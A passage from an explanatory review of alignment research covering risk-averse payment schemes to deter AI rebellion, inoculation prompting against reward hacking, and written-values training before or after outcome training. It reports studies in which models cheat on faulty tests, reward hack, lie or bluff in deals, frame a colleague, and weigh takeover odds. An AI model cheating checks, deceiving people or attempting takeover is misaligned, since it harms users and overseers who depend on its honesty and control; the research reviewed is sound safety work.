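|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | More than half of everything | More than 98% of everything |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.000001 | About $690,000 | About $3.9 million |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.01 | About $70 | About $394 |

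Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. But no offer is large enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect the method to work for AI systems that might fail to take over, and hope those systems will help align more powerful ones.

They argue that such an AI could still be useful in business because it would be risk-averse about its own money but not its employer's. Hedge funds already design bonuses so that cautious traders take worthwhile risks with the fund's money. But a model trained on profit might not distinguish its own money from the company's, and could become too cautious with both.

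Risk aversion also does little to prevent dishonesty when an agent has almost no chance of getting caught, because a profitable lie then carries little risk. Too much risk aversion could even make theft more attractive. An AI with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Current models are only mildly risk-averse. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk when the stakes were low, and about 15% when they reached $10 million. An AI with α = 0.000001 would give up 86% of the average value of a coin flip for $10 million.

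Training can make models more cautious. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate at which it chose the safe, cooperative option from 2% to about 70%. The researchers acknowledge that a safeguard that fails about 30% of the time is not reliable.

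In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models to behave as if a written description of a risk-averse character were always in their prompt. On the standard test, the two Gemma models became about as cautious without the description as they were with it, but the two Qwen models improved much less. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. All four also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

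Thornley co-authored both papers. Both rely largely on what models choose in hypothetical situations, so neither can show what a model would do with a real opportunity to take over.

Critics in a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that, when people can't check its work, an AI that wanted a safe $500 might give alignment advice that sounded good but would not work. A co-author of the report replied that developers should pay the $500 whether or not they accept the advice, then add a bonus once they can judge its quality. Honest advice would then be the better choice for the AI, if it believed that people would eventually be able to tell good advice from bad.

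### Telling the model that a shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from cheating without stopping the cheating. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that a particular shortcut is acceptable, and they remove this instruction before releasing the model. Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025 (Tan et al., 2025; Wichers et al., 2025).

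Both papers explain the effect by how much training has to change the model. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time and the reward will push this to 100%. Without the instruction, training has to add 90 percentage points. If the instruction alone makes the model cheat 80% of the time, training has to add only 20. If half of that change carries over to prompts without the instruction, the model will cheat 20% of the time on those prompts. But half of any gain in useful skills would also fail to carry over, which is a possible drawback of the method.

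The method has worked in some reinforcement-learning experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle during training, but rarely did so once the researchers removed the instruction. The models had little chance to practise honest solutions while they were cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to cheat without the instruction also became more misaligned in other situations, including one in which they could frame a human colleague. Models trained with the instruction cheated too, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This supports Anthropic's earlier result, although Jose and Stastny note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit.

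The misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The model behaved well without a system prompt, but some harmless system prompts, such as a request to be direct and honest, brought out misaligned answers. In another experiment, training the model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced this problem. Instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer brought out the misbehaviour, but the exact training instruction still did in 11.6% of answers.

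According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

A developer could try the method on a simulated business by telling the model that it is playing a game in which bluffing is allowed. But a real shopkeeper's instructions might look much like the game's, with the same suppliers, prices and request for profit. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the model could then bluff for the shopkeeper too.

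### Written values before or after outcome training

Developers can also train a model on documents about good conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on such documents throughout base-model training chose the misaligned option 9% of the time after SFT and DPO, when the prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. A model trained without them chose it 34% of the time. Adding the documents during the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Training on them lowered scores on tests of ability by at most four percentage points. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning on outcomes.

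*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written values would survive later training that favoured profit. The models assigned crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model first read 190 million tokens about the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the training was repeated with 164 of the examples (2%) favouring profit, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the first model did.

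Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even on tasks that never favoured profit over the charter. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

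The instruction worked when given during training, but Jose and Stastny had a similar disappointment when they tried to inoculate a model by teaching it the same idea beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers agreed with this, even under challenge, but after reinforcement learning it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

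Teaching a model good behaviour afterwards can remove most of its bad behaviour, but standard tests may understate how much remains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from standard tests. They were about ten times as common when the prompt resembled the coding task, though still only 0.4% of answers.

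The order of stages matters, but these experiments don't show which order is best. Baines and colleagues cite conflicting results. Anthropic found that the effects of documents about its constitution could persist through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Baines and colleagues also ran their main tests in one simple invented setting, usually with one training run per condition.

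The later stage's rewards may matter more than its place in the training order. If lying is the most profitable move in even a few simulated deals, those deals could have the same effect as the 164 examples that favoured profit. Developers who want written values to last would have to find and fix such deals, or make honesty the better strategy in them.

### Leaving an environment out

If developers can't repair an environment, they can stop training on it, as Anthropic did with its business training. This removes the direct reward for misconduct and doesn't depend on a monitor or a promise of payment. But the model may become worse at legitimate parts of the work, such as spotting fraud and negotiating.

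The company that gives up the training bears some of this cost through lost sales. Its customers bear some too, because their agents may pay more or fall for scams, especially when dealing with agents from companies that kept the training. The benefit goes mostly to other people, such as suppliers and shoppers, who still suffer from any dishonesty in rival companies' models.

Commercial pressure can also discourage misconduct, because a business that could be prosecuted if its agent fixes prices has reason to pay for a model that refuses to. That incentive is weaker when the misconduct is hard to detect or the victims can't easily sue.

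A company could also bring back the behaviour by accident through distillation, if it fine-tunes its next model on transcripts of a model from a rival that kept the training. An agreement between companies to avoid such training would therefore need to cover the sources of their imitation data as well as their rewards.
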